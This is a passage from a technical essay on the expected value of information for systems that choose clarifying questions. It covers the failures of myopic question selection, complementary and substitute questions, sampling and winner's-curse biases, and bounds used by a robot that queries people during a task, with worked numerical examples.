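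With a continuous range of decisions, a weak answer has a small value, but not zero. Suppose a heating system must choose a temperature for someone who is equally likely to want 19 or 21 degrees, and the loss is the square of the error. Without asking, it chooses 20 degrees and loses 1. An answer that is 60% reliable moves its choice by 0.2 degrees and is worth 0.04. At 55% reliability, the answer is worth only 0.01, so halving its advantage over a coin toss removes three quarters of its value.

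The heating example also shows that the theorem doesn't settle whether asking several questions has increasing returns. The theorem is about making one answer slightly more informative, but a question selector decides how many whole answers to collect. A second answer at 60% reliability is worth 0.037 to the heating system, slightly less than the first. One-step selection may reject both answers as not worth asking for, but it doesn't miss any extra value from combining them.

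An additional answer can add more value than the one before it. Frazier and Powell (2010) studied how to divide a limited number of measurements among several options before choosing one, in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*. In *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, Wang and Powell (2016) describe the resulting curve of value against number of measurements as S-shaped, with the first measurements adding very little, the next ones adding more, and later ones adding less again.

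A simple case has one option of known reward and a second option whose reward is uncertain. The belief about the second option is a normal distribution with variance σ₀², and its mean is Δ below the reward of the first. Each question gives a reading of the second option's reward with noise variance σ_W². The value of n readings is

v(n) = s × f(−Δ/s), where s² = σ₀² × n / (n + σ_W²/σ₀²) and f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

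Here s is the standard deviation of the amount by which the readings will move the estimate, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With Δ = 1, σ₀ = 1 and σ_W = 4, the results are:

| Readings | Total value | Average gain per additional reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.0021 |
| 20 | 0.031 | 0.0017 |
| 40 | 0.049 | 0.0009 |
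| 80 | 0.063 | 0.0004 |

The first reading is worth about a millionth of a unit, though perfect information is worth 0.083. If each reading also lowers utility by 0.001, one-step selection would take no readings, even though taking 20 would bring a net gain of 0.011.

In *The Knowledge Gradient*, Powell attributes this shape to very noisy experiments. Noise is necessary when the system keeps repeating one question, because repeating a question adds nothing after an error-free answer. Boutilier's example has no noise, and its returns increase because answers to different questions are worth more together than separately.

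Increasing returns also affect how a system should spread its questions. Frazier and Powell found that when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some than to divide the measurements equally among all of them. They also proved that the value of information becomes concave once every option has been measured enough times.

### Complementary questions

To define how questions combine, let EVOI(S) be the value of hearing the answers to all the questions in a set S before deciding. Two questions are *complementary* if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts:

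EVOI({q₁, q₂}) > EVOI({q₁}) + EVOI({q₂})

Two questions are *complements* if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* if it is worth less. In Boutilier's example, the questions about outcomes 1 and 2 are complements. Each is worth zero alone, but half the time asking both identifies the person's type and raises the reward from 0.75 to 0.95, so the pair is worth 0.10. For Howard's bidding company, information about its own cost and the rival's bid was also complementary.

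*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives an example from weather forecasting. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is less useful once the other is known. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close.

Chen and Waggoner also define the terms for larger sets. Questions are substitutes if the gain from an additional answer never rises as the system learns more of the others, and complements if it never falls. Both definitions depend on the decision as well as the questions. Chen and Waggoner looked for non-trivial pieces of information that would be substitutes in every decision problem, with largely negative results. A designer therefore can't classify a set of questions once and assume the label holds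 for every task.

Whether two answers are complements or substitutes also depends on how reliable they are. In the original three-plan example, one answer to "A or B?" at 60% reliability is worth zero, but two are worth 0.20, so they are complements. At 80% reliability, one answer is worth 1.0 and two are worth 1.64, less than twice as much, so they are substitutes.

Some complementary questions are useful only for choosing what to ask next. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) describes prediction problems in which one feature shows which of many others is relevant. A preference question can do the same. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two options, and the right choice depends on the person's answer to one of ten yes-or-no questions. An eleventh question reveals which of the ten matters. All possibilities are equally likely,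 and the answers are error-free.

Without asking anything, the assistant chooses correctly half the time. The answer to the eleventh question doesn't favour either option, so its one-step value is zero. Asking any of the other ten raises the chance of a correct choice to 55%, because each has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that matters. Myopic selection asks one of these and then has no basis for choosing another, because every remaining question has a one-step value of zero. Asking the eleventh question first, and then the one it points to, would let the assistant choose correctly every time.

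### How much one-step selection can lose

In that example, one-step selection gains 5 percentage points out of a possible 50. With n questions instead of ten, it would gain 1/n of what is possible, so the share can be arbitrarily close to zero. In Boutilier's example it is zero. Krause and Guestrin (2009) note in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that greedy selection has no performance guarantee in general.

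Choosing questions by their one-step value can also lead to asking too many. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, studied systems that must keep testing until they know which of several classes the truth belongs to. They found that choosing tests by one-step value can perform very poorly. A related rule based on information gain failed because of what they call "complementarities among tests".

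Complementary questions are hard for other methods as well. Suppose that five answers out of forty are useful together, but any set missing one of them is worthless. A program that has no information about the problem's structure and can only compute the value of one set at a time will get zero until it tries a set containing all five. There are 658,008 ways to choose five questions from forty. Chen and Waggoner proved that for complements in general, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value without an exponential number of such computations. To do better, a program has to use information about how the answers relate to each other and to the decision.

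### Recognising the failure

If every one-step score is near zero but perfect information is worth several times the query cost, the scores may be too low. In Boutilier's example, the highest score is zero and perfect information is worth 0.20, ten times the query cost. In the three-plan example with 60% reliability, the highest score is 0 and perfect information is worth 3. Low scores alone don't indicate a problem, because they also occur when the system already has enough information. If perfect information is worth less than the query cost, the system should stop asking questions.

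A high value of perfect information doesn't prove that more questions are worth asking. If people answered at random, perfect information in the three-plan example would still be worth 3, but no number of questions would help. The next step is therefore to compute the joint value of each of a few short series of questions and compare it with that series' total cost. When answers are noisy, a simple way to do this is to treat several independent answers to the same question as a single, more reliable answer.

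It also helps to record which decision would be best after each hypothetical answer, and by how much. If the same decision is always best, but sometimes only by a very small margin, a second answer may change which decision is best. In Boutilier's example, the margin shrinks from 0.40 to 0.025 after a favourable answer.

### When the loss is small

The basic failure does not occur if at least one available question could, by itself, change the decision and improve it enough to be worth asking. Such a question is more likely to exist when the leading decisions are nearly tied or when people answer reliably.

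It also depends on which questions the system may ask. Boutilier's system asks about one outcome at a time, but it could offer the person a choice between gamble 1 and the safe decision. Someone of type 1 would pick the gamble, and everyone else would pick the safe decision. With error-free answers, this question is worth 0.2/6 = 0.033, more than its cost of 0.02. A myopic system that used such comparisons would average about 3.3 questions and end up with 0.883 after costs, close to the 0.897 from the best series of questions about single outcomes.

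The same reasoning applies to any error-free comparison between the currently best decision a* and an alternative a. The system can simply follow the person's choice, so the question is worth at least

E[max(U(a) − U(a*), 0)]

A question's one-step value is positive whenever the person might prefer the alternative. This guarantee fails when people make mistakes, because following their choice can then do harm.

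Whitmeyer shows that the design of the information matters too. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the belief, and assumes that the decision-maker can obtain the most useful information of any given amount. Then marginal returns never increase, and even the first small amount has a positive value. In the three-plan example, an answer at 60% reliability provides about 0.028 bits of information and is worth nothing. A source that revealed the truth 2.9% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would provide the same number of bits and be worth 0.086. Where there is a choice, a question that is occasionally decisive can therefore be better than one that always shifts the belief slightly. But people can answer only certain questions, and the ideal one may not be among them.

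Wang and Powell proved that when returns do diminish, one-step selection with a budget of N measurements achieves at least 1 − ((N − 1)/N)^N of the best possible gain. That is 75% for two measurements, 67% for five and never less than 63%. Unlike the guarantee for greedy shortlists, this one covers the gain over deciding immediately. However, the proof uses an unusual measure of performance, which averages over sets of measurements without accounting for the system having chosen them in response to earlier results.

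For two options with independent normal beliefs, Wang and Powell found diminishing returns between measurements of the two options when their estimated rewards start out equal, or when the measurements are precise or numerous enough. Returns diminish when the square of the initial gap between the estimates is no larger than the combined variance of the changes that the measurements are expected to make to them.

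Whether returns diminish also depends on the form of the loss. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, obtained diminishing returns by restricting the decision problem, using a quadratic loss like the one in the heating example. But Chade and Schlee showed that a quadratic payoff isn't enough by itself, by constructing a case in which the value of information is convex in the number of observations, so its returns never diminish.

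A particular answer can make a further question more valuable, even if returns diminish on average. Wang and Powell proved that with independent normal beliefs and noisy measurements, there is always some series of results that makes a measurement worth more. An unexpected result can make two options look equally good, so that the next measurement could determine which one to choose. A system that has stopped asking should therefore recompute its scores if it learns something new from another source.

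Sometimes myopic selection fails only at the first question. If a designer forces Boutilier's system to start by asking about outcome 1, the one-step values become useful immediately. The best next question is worth 0.20 after a favourable answer and 0.05 after an unfavourable one, both well above the query cost. Myopic selection then identifies the type in 2.83 questions on average, only slightly more than the best possible 2.67. The designer must choose the first question well, because some questions that score zero at the start don't help later either. For example, asking about the exact reward of outcome 7 gives no information about the person's type and leaves every other score at zero.

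## When the one-step value is too high: answers that would come anyway, and noisy estimates

A question's one-step value compares deciding with its answer to deciding with what the system knows now. If the system would learn some of the same things anyway, through a later question or through experience, the answer adds less than this value suggests, and the system may spend too much effort getting it. The value can also be too high because programs usually estimate it from random samples and an assumed response model, and errors in either can make a useless question look worth asking.

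### Substitute questions

Two questions are substitutes if the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values. In the simplest example from Chen and Waggoner, two signals both reveal the result of the same coin toss, so the second adds nothing. Usually the overlap is only partial, as with two 80%-reliable answers to "A or B?" in the three-plan example.

Suppose the person will answer "A or B?" on a form tomorrow, before the system has to choose a plan. Asking today as well raises the total value from 1.0 to 1.64, so today's question adds only 0.64. If asking carries a penalty of 0.80, a system using one-step selection still asks today, because the question's one-step value is 1.0, and it ends up 0.16 worse off than if it had waited for the form.

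In general, if the system will receive a set of answers L whatever it does, a question q adds

EVOI(L ∪ {q}) − EVOI(L)

The value that q adds to the later information L is less than its score EVOI({q}) when q and L are substitutes and more when they are complements, so later information doesn't always make a score too high. With a correct response model, the added value is never negative, so the most the system can lose by asking a redundant question is the query cost.

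Two questions can overlap in one respect and complement each other in another. In a second example from Chen and Waggoner, the decision-maker has to guess two independent yes-or-no facts. Either signal alone reveals the first fact, but only the two together reveal the second. The signals are substitutes if guessing the first fact correctly is worth more, and complements if guessing the second correctly is worth more.

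The system's own later questions can also substitute for the one it is considering. Suppose it can ask for a carefully considered answer, which is perfectly reliable and costs 2, or a quick answer, which is 80% reliable and costs 0.1. The careful answer is worth 3, for a net gain of 1.0, and one quick answer has a net gain of 0.9, so a system using one-step selection asks for the careful answer. But three quick answers with independent mistakes are together worth 1.96 and cost 0.3, for a net gain of 1.66.

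### How much value later answers remove

Cohn and colleagues measured this effect in 2010 with their seven-state tree. The agent takes two actions and ends in one of four states, with rewards of 1, 0.4, 0 and 0. In this version of the task, it knows the rewards but not how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and it starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can ask about one action in one state.

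The agent asked the question with the highest expected myopic gain, the one-step score for whole policies. It then unexpectedly received the answers to one or two random questions, which could include the one it had asked. Cohn and colleagues compared these results with a case where the agent asked nothing and received only the random answers, to isolate what its own question had added.

| Random answers received afterwards | Gain the agent computed | Value its question added |
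|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0212 | 0.0202 |
| One | 0.0212 | 0.0164 |
| Two | 0.0212 | 0.0121 |

The computed gain is the same in every row because the agent didn't expect any further answers. The agent would ask at any query cost up to this gain, a limit that is 29% too high if one more answer arrives and 75% too high if two do. At a query cost of 0.015, asking would still be worthwhile if one more answer arrived, but would lose about 0.003 if two did.

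The agent still chose good questions. With two further answers, its total gain was 0.0382, compared with 0.0385 for the best single question in hindsight. In this task, the one-step score was therefore a better guide to which question to ask than to whether to ask at all. The advantage of careful choice over a random question also shrank from 0.0065 to 0.0046 as more information arrived.

We can roughly repeat this calculation for the other tasks by subtracting the value of random questions alone from the total, using the published averages. For reward questions in the tree, the value added falls from 0.058 to about 0.029 after one random answer and 0.012 after two. For reward questions in the nine-state grid, it falls from 1.23 to about 0.97 and then 0.67. For transition questions in the grid, it hardly falls, probably because the grid has 32 possible transition questions and the tree has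 only six, so a random answer in the grid seldom overlaps with the answer to the agent's own question.

Random extra answers are a mild test of the method. Cohn and colleagues point out that it would do much worse if the information it asked for were certain to arrive later, because it would be asking for something it was about to learn anyway. A designer who knows what information will arrive can correct for this by including that information in both terms of the score. For example, if the person always reviews the plan before the system carries it out, the program should simulate that review both with and without the question.

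### The value of waiting

Asking later may be better than asking now, even if the robot wouldn't get the information without asking. Suppose an answer is worth 4 to a robot if its work takes it into the kitchen and 0 otherwise, the chance of going there is 50%, and the query cost is 1. The one-step value is 2, so one-step selection asks immediately, for an expected net gain of 1. If the robot instead asks only when it reaches the kitchen, it gains 4 − 1 = 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. The one-step value of 2 is correct relative to never asking, but it doesn't account for the option of asking later.

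If the agent may ask only one question, waiting also helps it ask a more relevant one. In the tree, an agent that has to ask at the start asks about an action in the state that can lead to the reward of 1. It reaches that state only half the time, and otherwise the answer is useless. An agent that moves first can ask about whichever state it has reached. The answer raises its chance of getting the reward by the same amount in either state, so with rewards of 1 and 0.4, waiting is worth 1.4 times as much as asking at the start.

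Cohn and colleagues turned this into a rule called "Ask When Impacts Next Action". The agent finds the question with the highest score and works out the best policy after each possible answer. If all these policies begin with the same action, the agent takes that action without asking and repeats the procedure in the next state. It asks only when the answer could change what it does next. They tested the rule in the grid, allowing one question per run:

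| When the agent asks | Gain from transition questions | Gain from reward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before its first action | 0.715 | 1.23 |
| When the answer could change its next action | 0.869 | 1.23 |
| With a 50% chance at each step | 0.750 | 1.18 |

For transition questions, the rule raised the gain by 22%, and even waiting for a random time helped. The grid has two harmful squares, with rewards of −10 and −2, and the agent's actions don't always take it where it intends to go. If it waits, it finds out which of these squares it has ended up near and can ask about the actions that matter there. Reward questions help the agent choose a route, so their answers are useful before it sets off and waiting gains nothing.

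Better timing may not explain the whole improvement. Cohn (2016) notes in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* that the agent also learned from the transitions and rewards it observed before asking. The rule assumes that the person will still be available later and that the query cost won't rise.

Waiting doesn't help if nothing will change in the meantime. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) studies agents that see the reward for their last action only if they query it, which carries a penalty. If such an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, it should make all its queries at the start, because a step without a query leaves it with the same knowledge and less time to use it. But if the agent moves between states, it can learn how its actions affect the world without querying, and it is sometimes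 best to do that first so that it can choose its queries better. It also shouldn't query the reward of a state it can't avoid, such as the starting position in chess.

### Bias from taking the maximum of sampled averages

Programs often estimate the expected reward of each decision after an answer by drawing reward functions at random from the updated belief and averaging. Each average is unbiased, but the highest one tends to be too high, because an average that is too high by chance is more likely to come out on top. Goda (2016), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, derives this from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values.

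In the three-plan example with 60% reliability, "A or B?" is worth nothing on its own, but after the answer "A", plan A is only 0.08 worse than the compromise C. The program records A's inflated value when the sample makes A look better than C and records 7 when it makes A look worse, so the errors don't cancel.

| Reward functions sampled for each average | Average score if the value without asking is exact | Average score if the program also samples that value |
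|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The true value is zero throughout. At a query cost of 0.05, a program that uses 100 samples would often ask this question even though the answer is worthless. The scores in the last column are lower because the program subtracts the value without asking, which is also a maximum of averages and so is also too high. Goda notes that the two biases don't generally cancel and that it is hard to tell which will be larger. If the program instead uses one shared set of reward functions for both terms, as the method of Vendrov and colleagues does, the score can't fall below zero, so any error in the score of a worthless question must be upward.

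Estimates of the value of perfect information are instead too low on average. The program can find the best decision for each sampled reward function exactly, so it overestimates only the value it subtracts, which is the value of the best decision without more information. With 10 samples, the average estimate in the example is 2.77 instead of 3.

More samples reduce the bias, but slowly when the program has to sample the answers too. *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that an error of size ε requires a number of sampled answers proportional to 1/ε² and, for each answer, a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much computation. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives a matching rule for dividing a fixed budget when estimating information gain, whose estimates have a similar bias.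 For a million samples, the rule gives roughly 10,000 answers with 100 samples each. A question with only two or three possible answers is easier, because the program can check them all and spend the whole budget on the averages.

Multilevel Monte Carlo needs less computation for the same accuracy. It starts with a rough estimate that uses one sample per average, then adds corrections for the change from one sample to two, from two to four, and so on. Each correction uses the same samples for the two estimates it compares, so it varies little and takes few repetitions to estimate. Goda removes the bias by choosing at random how far to carry the corrections. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) extends the approach to imperfect information, which includes people's fallible answers.

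A simpler remedy is to use one set of samples to choose the best decision after each answer and another to estimate that decision's reward. The second set isn't biased towards the chosen decision, but the estimate is slightly too low because the program sometimes chooses the wrong decision. With 100 samples in each set, the worthless question scores −0.02 on average instead of 0.08. Computing both versions gives a rough idea of how much sampling error matters.

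### The winner's curse

Choosing the question with the highest score adds another upward bias, even if each score is right on average, because the winning question's score is likely to be too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect for decisions in general. In its example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

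The bias grows with the number of candidates. If the questions are equally good and the errors are independent, the winning score is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. For example, if a system scores 100 worthless questions with a standard error of 0.02, the best one will appear to be worth about 0.05. The bias is smaller when the scores share some of their error, as they do when computed from the same sampled reward functions. It is also smaller when the questions differ more in true value. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some wrong simulation figures, but the corrected figures still show this effect of differing true values.

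The tree experiment may contain a small example. Two questions were tied for best, and the computed gain had a standard deviation of 0.0018 between runs. The higher of two independent estimates with that much noise would be about 0.001 too high on average, which matches the gap between the computed gain of 0.0212 and the actual gain of 0.0202. Cohn and colleagues regarded the two figures as close. Random error in the actual gain could also explain part of the gap.

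To remove this bias, the program can choose the winning question with one set of samples, then score it again with a fresh set. It compares the new score with the query cost. This takes little extra computation, because only one question needs a second score. Smith and Winkler instead recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. For example, if the questions' true values vary about as much as the sampling errors, the program should halve each score's distance from the average. This adjustment can also change which question wins when some scores are noisier than others.

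### Perfect information as a stand-in

Some programs avoid modelling imperfect answers by using the value of perfect information as the score. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper from 1999, used this shortcut for an agent that learns by trying actions. Let q be the unknown long-run reward of an action. Learning q exactly is useful in two cases:

- The action isn't the current favourite, but q turns out to be higher than the favourite's expected reward. The agent switches to it and gains the difference.
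- The action is the current favourite, but q turns out to be lower than the expected reward of the second-best action. The agent switches away and gains the difference.

The value of perfect information about that action is the average of these gains over the agent's belief about q. The agent adds this value to the action's expected reward and takes the action with the highest total. Dearden and colleagues describe the value as an upper bound on the one-step value of trying the action, since a single trial gives less information than learning q exactly.

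The bound may be far above the true value. In the three-plan example, it is three times the value of "A or B?" even at 80% reliability. For the previous section's uncertain option with very noisy readings, perfect information is worth about 80,000 times as much as the first reading. The shortcut can also change the ranking of questions, because it gives the same score to an easy question and a confusing one about the same thing.

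The formula can also give a value that is too low, because it leaves out what learning about one action reveals about the others. In the three-plan example, it gives a value of 1.8 for learning A's reward, because there is a 60% chance that A is worth 10, which is 3 more than C. But if A turns out to be worth 0, the system also learns that B is worth 10, so it gains 3 over C either way, and the full value is 3.

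Krueger and colleagues used perfect-information values to decide how many times an agent should observe each reward when every observation carries a penalty. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, their agents collected more reward than agents using another method, but made so many observations that the penalties left them worse off overall. They did better in a Y-shaped environment, where most states are unavoidable and the agents correctly ignored them. The experiments were small and preliminary, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that a lower setting for how readily the agents ask might have corrected the excess.

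The value of perfect information is safer to use for rejecting questions than for choosing them. In health economics, *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) treats the value of perfect information about a subset of a model's unknowns as an upper limit on the value of a new study of them. A question selector can likewise reject any question whose upper limit is below the query cost and compute actual scores only for the rest, though the rejected questions may still be valuable in combination.

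### Overrating the person's answers

If the response model makes people seem more reliable than they are, the scores will be too high however many samples the program uses. This can do more harm than wasting a question, because the system will act on answers it should have ignored.

Suppose the program in the three-plan example assumes 80% reliability when people are right only 60% of the time. It calculates that asking "A or B?" is worth 1.0, asks, and chooses whichever plan the person names. That plan is right 60% of the time, so the average reward is 6. Without asking, the program would have chosen C and received 7. Asking lowers the average reward by 1.0, before subtracting the query cost. The rule that information never has a negative value holds only if the program interprets the answers correctly.

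The program can also underestimate how accurate people are. If it assumes they are right 60% of the time when the true rate is 80%, it scores the question at zero and misses a real gain of 1.0. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* favours setting the precision β too low rather than too high. That is sound advice for interpreting answers the system already has, but a low β can make the system skip useful questions.

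A wrong β can also lead the system to request the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation from the same work, people were very reliable when comparing two options but poor at demonstrating what they wanted. A robot that assumed the same β for both learned less, mainly because it requested the wrong kind of feedback. When the assumed values were all too high and demonstrations were the most reliable, misinterpreting the feedback was a larger problem than choosing the wrong kind. Those robots chose by information gain, but EVOI depends on the same response model.

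The remedy is to fit β in a calibration task with a known reward function. In a study with seven participants, the researchers fitted β on four known reward functions and tested it on a fifth. Fitting β helped the robot learn from demonstrations, which were hard to give with the controls, and helped even more when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference when the robot used only comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

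A short calibration leaves considerable uncertainty. If someone gets 16 out of 20 test questions right, the estimated reliability is 80% with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In the three-plan example, the value of "A or B?" ranges from about 0.5 to 1.9 within one standard error of that estimate. The test questions should also be about as hard as the real ones, since people make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better.

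## Asking during a task: two errors that can offset each other

A robot that asks questions while it works has to decide at every step whether to ask now or carry on and perhaps ask later. Myers and colleagues built a question selector for this situation and named two errors in the values it uses. In one of their examples, a self-driving car comes up behind a slower car on a crowded highway and can't move further left. An aggressive passenger would want it to move right and overtake, while a more cautious one would want it to slow down. To find out which kind of passenger it has, the car asks them to choose between the two actions.

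### How the robot decides whether to ask

Before it meets the person, the robot trains on many tasks, where each task ω has its own reward function. Training produces a function Q(s, a; ω), the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for task ω. The robot's belief is a probability distribution over these tasks. The tasks start out equally likely unless the designer has a better starting point.

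At each step of the real task, the robot computes the EVOI of questions that compare two actions available in its current state, using the highest average Q as the value of each belief. If the highest EVOI exceeds a threshold c, the robot asks that question and updates its belief. It then takes the action with the highest average Q.

This follows the method as Myers and colleagues describe it in words, not their printed formula, which has a maximum in the wrong place. Their response model is the logistic one with Q-values in place of rewards, so it assumes that people compare two actions by where each would lead if the robot acted optimally for them afterwards.

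The threshold serves as the query cost. Myers and colleagues chose a value that produced about as many questions as they wanted, without measuring how much a question burdens people.

### Two assumptions about later steps

Averaging Q-values saves a lot of computation. The car has five actions, which make ten pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are twenty possible answers at every step. To calculate exactly what the car could achieve after each answer, the program would need a new policy for each of the twenty resulting beliefs. Training the policy for a single driving task took 60,000 simulated steps, so the program instead averages 100 Q-functions it already has.

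Each of those Q-functions describes a car that knows its task, so their average is the expected return of a car that chooses its next action without knowing the task and then acts optimally for the true task. Myers and colleagues point out that this average is too optimistic (an error called *optimistic myopia*) if the best policies for different tasks differ substantially later on, because the car may still not know which one to follow.

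They also define EVOI as the gain from one answer if the robot asks nothing more during the run. A robot that can ask again will do better than that, so the assumption leads to *pessimistic myopia*.

Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors "may actually counteract each other". If the policies for different tasks disagree at some later point, the average Q is too high because it leaves out the robot's uncertainty there. But a question at that point is also likely to have a high EVOI, so the robot will probably ask it and learn which policy to follow. Its return will then be nearly as high as the average Q, and higher than if it had never asked again.

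### The same shortcut in planning research

The highest average Q is the value that QMDP gives to a belief, although Myers and colleagues don't use that name. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP for problems in which an agent can't fully observe the state. Here the hidden part of the state is the person's reward function, which stays the same throughout the task.

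QMDP works well when information arrives without the robot having to seek it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) applies it to a robot that a person steers and that helps once it can guess their goal. The person gives input continuously, so the robot learns the goal without asking. In other domains of this kind, researchers had found that QMDP performed about as well as methods that plan to gather information. It also spared people frequent questions, which they would probably find frustrating. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) adds that QMDP performs poorly when the robot has to take extra actions to gather information.

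Myers and colleagues' robot learns about the person only from answers to its questions, so the assumption that it will soon know the task is roughly true only if it goes on to ask some.

An agent using this score still asks some questions, because an answer can change which action currently has the highest average Q. But the score counts only the improvement in the next action, including that action's long-run consequences. It leaves out any help the answer would give with later actions, because both terms of the score already assume perfect knowledge from the next step on.

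### Bounds on the true value

Suppose the robot takes its next action without asking, then asks whatever later questions are worthwhile. Let V(b) be its expected return under belief b, after subtracting the cost of those questions. Two simpler quantities bracket this value:

N(b) = max_π E[V^π(s; ω)]

K(b) = max_a E[Q(s, a; ω)]

N is the *no-more-questions value*. V^π(s; ω) is the return of policy π for a person with reward function ω, and the robot has to pick one policy for everyone it might be serving. K is the *known-after-this-step value*, the same as the highest average Q. The bounds are

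N(b) ≤ V(b) ≤ K(b)

The lower bound holds because the robot can always choose to ask nothing more. For the upper bound, let a be the next action. If the person's reward function is ω, the robot's return can't exceed Q(s, a; ω), however much it learns afterwards, because Q(s, a; ω) assumes the best possible behaviour after a. Its average return is therefore at most the average of Q(s, a; ω) over the belief, and K is the highest such average for any action a. Query costs can only lower the return.

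*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves both bounds for partially observable problems in general. The bounds depend on a correct model, so the true value can lie outside them if the Q-functions contain learning errors or the response model is wrong.

The same work describes a tighter upper bound, the *fast informed bound*, which partly accounts for what the agent will observe. It doesn't help here because its formula reduces to the one for QMDP when the only hidden quantity is a reward function that never changes.

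The value of a question is the average of V after the answer, minus V without it. If the robot can ask at most one question before each action, the bounds on V give

Σ_r P(r | q) N(b_r) − K(b) ≤ value of q ≤ Σ_r P(r | q) K(b_r) − N(b)

where b_r is the belief after answer r, and the value doesn't yet include the query cost. If even the lower limit exceeds that cost, the robot should ask now. If the upper limit is below the cost, it should carry on.

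A selector normally uses the same approximation in both terms of the subtraction, which gives one of two scores:

No-more-questions score = Σ_r P(r | q) N(b_r) − N(b)

Known-after-this-step score = Σ_r P(r | q) K(b_r) − K(b)

Either score can be too high or too low, depending on which of its two terms has the larger error. For example, the no-more-questions score is too high when N undervalues the situation without the answer more than it undervalues the situations that follow the answer.

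If the answer reveals the whole reward function, the direction of each score's error is certain. The robot has nothing left to learn about the person after the answer, so N, V and K are equal at that point, and any error comes from estimating the value without the answer. So the no-more-questions score is never too low, and the known-after-this-step score is never too high.

### A robot at a fork

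Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of reaching a fork in its route, and gets a reward of 0 if it doesn't. At the fork, the correct turn gives a reward of 10 and the wrong turn gives 0. The user is equally likely to want either turn. Asking the user which turn they want gives a reliable answer but subtracts 1 from the robot's reward.

| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
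| Ask at the start | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Ask at the fork | 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5 |

The best plan is to wait, because half the time the robot never needs the answer.

At the start, assuming no further questions, the expected value is 2.5 without the answer and 5 with it. The score is the difference, 2.5, which is well above the query cost, so a robot that uses this score asks too early and ends up with 4 instead of 4.5. The correct score is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, because a robot that doesn't ask at the start can still ask at the fork.

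At the start, the value calculated by assuming the robot will know the preference after this step is 5 with or without the answer, because the robot doesn't have to choose a turn yet. The score is therefore 0, and the robot correctly waits. If it reaches the fork, each turn has an average Q of 5, and an answer would raise the value of the best turn to 10. The score there is 5, so the robot asks. Its expected return over the whole task is 4.5.

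Now suppose the person will be out of reach by the time the robot gets to the fork. Waiting then yields only 2.5, while asking at the start still yields 4. The answer at the start is worth the full 2.5, which matches the no-more-questions score. The known-after-this-step score is still 0, so a robot that uses it waits and loses 1.5.

The right decision depends on whether the person will be available later, but neither score does. If the robot can reach them at the fork with probability p, waiting yields 2.5 + 2p, so the robot should wait only if p is above 75%. Even if the person is certain to be available, the robot should ask at the start if interrupting them at the fork carries a penalty of more than 2.

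The robot that Myers and colleagues built couldn't have asked about the fork in advance. It compares only actions available in its present state, and before the fork neither type of user has a reason to prefer one action to another. To ask earlier, it would have to ask about future actions. Myers and colleagues do propose predicting future states and preparing questions several steps ahead, but they do so because their method assumes that people answer at once, and someone in a car in city traffic may need more time.

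### The opposite errors

The next example reverses the direction of both errors. A robot is fetching lunch and can go to a café or a bakery. The café has a sandwich that is certain to be worth 6 to the person. The bakery has two kinds of cake, and there is a 50% chance that the person likes cake. If they do, one kind is worth 10 to them and the other 0, and either kind is equally likely to be the one worth 10. If they don't, both are worth 0. The robot finds out which cakes are on sale only once it is inside the bakery, when it is too late to go to the café.

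Before it sets out, the robot can ask "Do you like cake?" for a penalty of 1. If it can't ask again later, this question is worthless. Even after a yes, the robot would have to guess which cake to buy, for an average of 5, so it should still go to the café, which is worth 6. If it can ask again from the bakery for another penalty of 1, a yes makes the bakery worth 9. The first question is then worth half of 9 − 6, or 1.5.

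The no-more-questions score is 0 in both cases. It is too low when the person is available later, because the two questions are complementary.

The known-after-this-step score is 2 in both cases. After a yes, K sets the bakery's value at 10, as if the robot will know which cake to buy once it gets there. This is slightly too high if the robot can ask from the bakery and much too high if it can't. When it can't, the robot asks a question whose answer is worthless, and half the time it then goes to the bakery and has to guess.

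The table gives the average return in each example, including query costs, for a robot that uses the same kind of value to choose both its questions and its actions.
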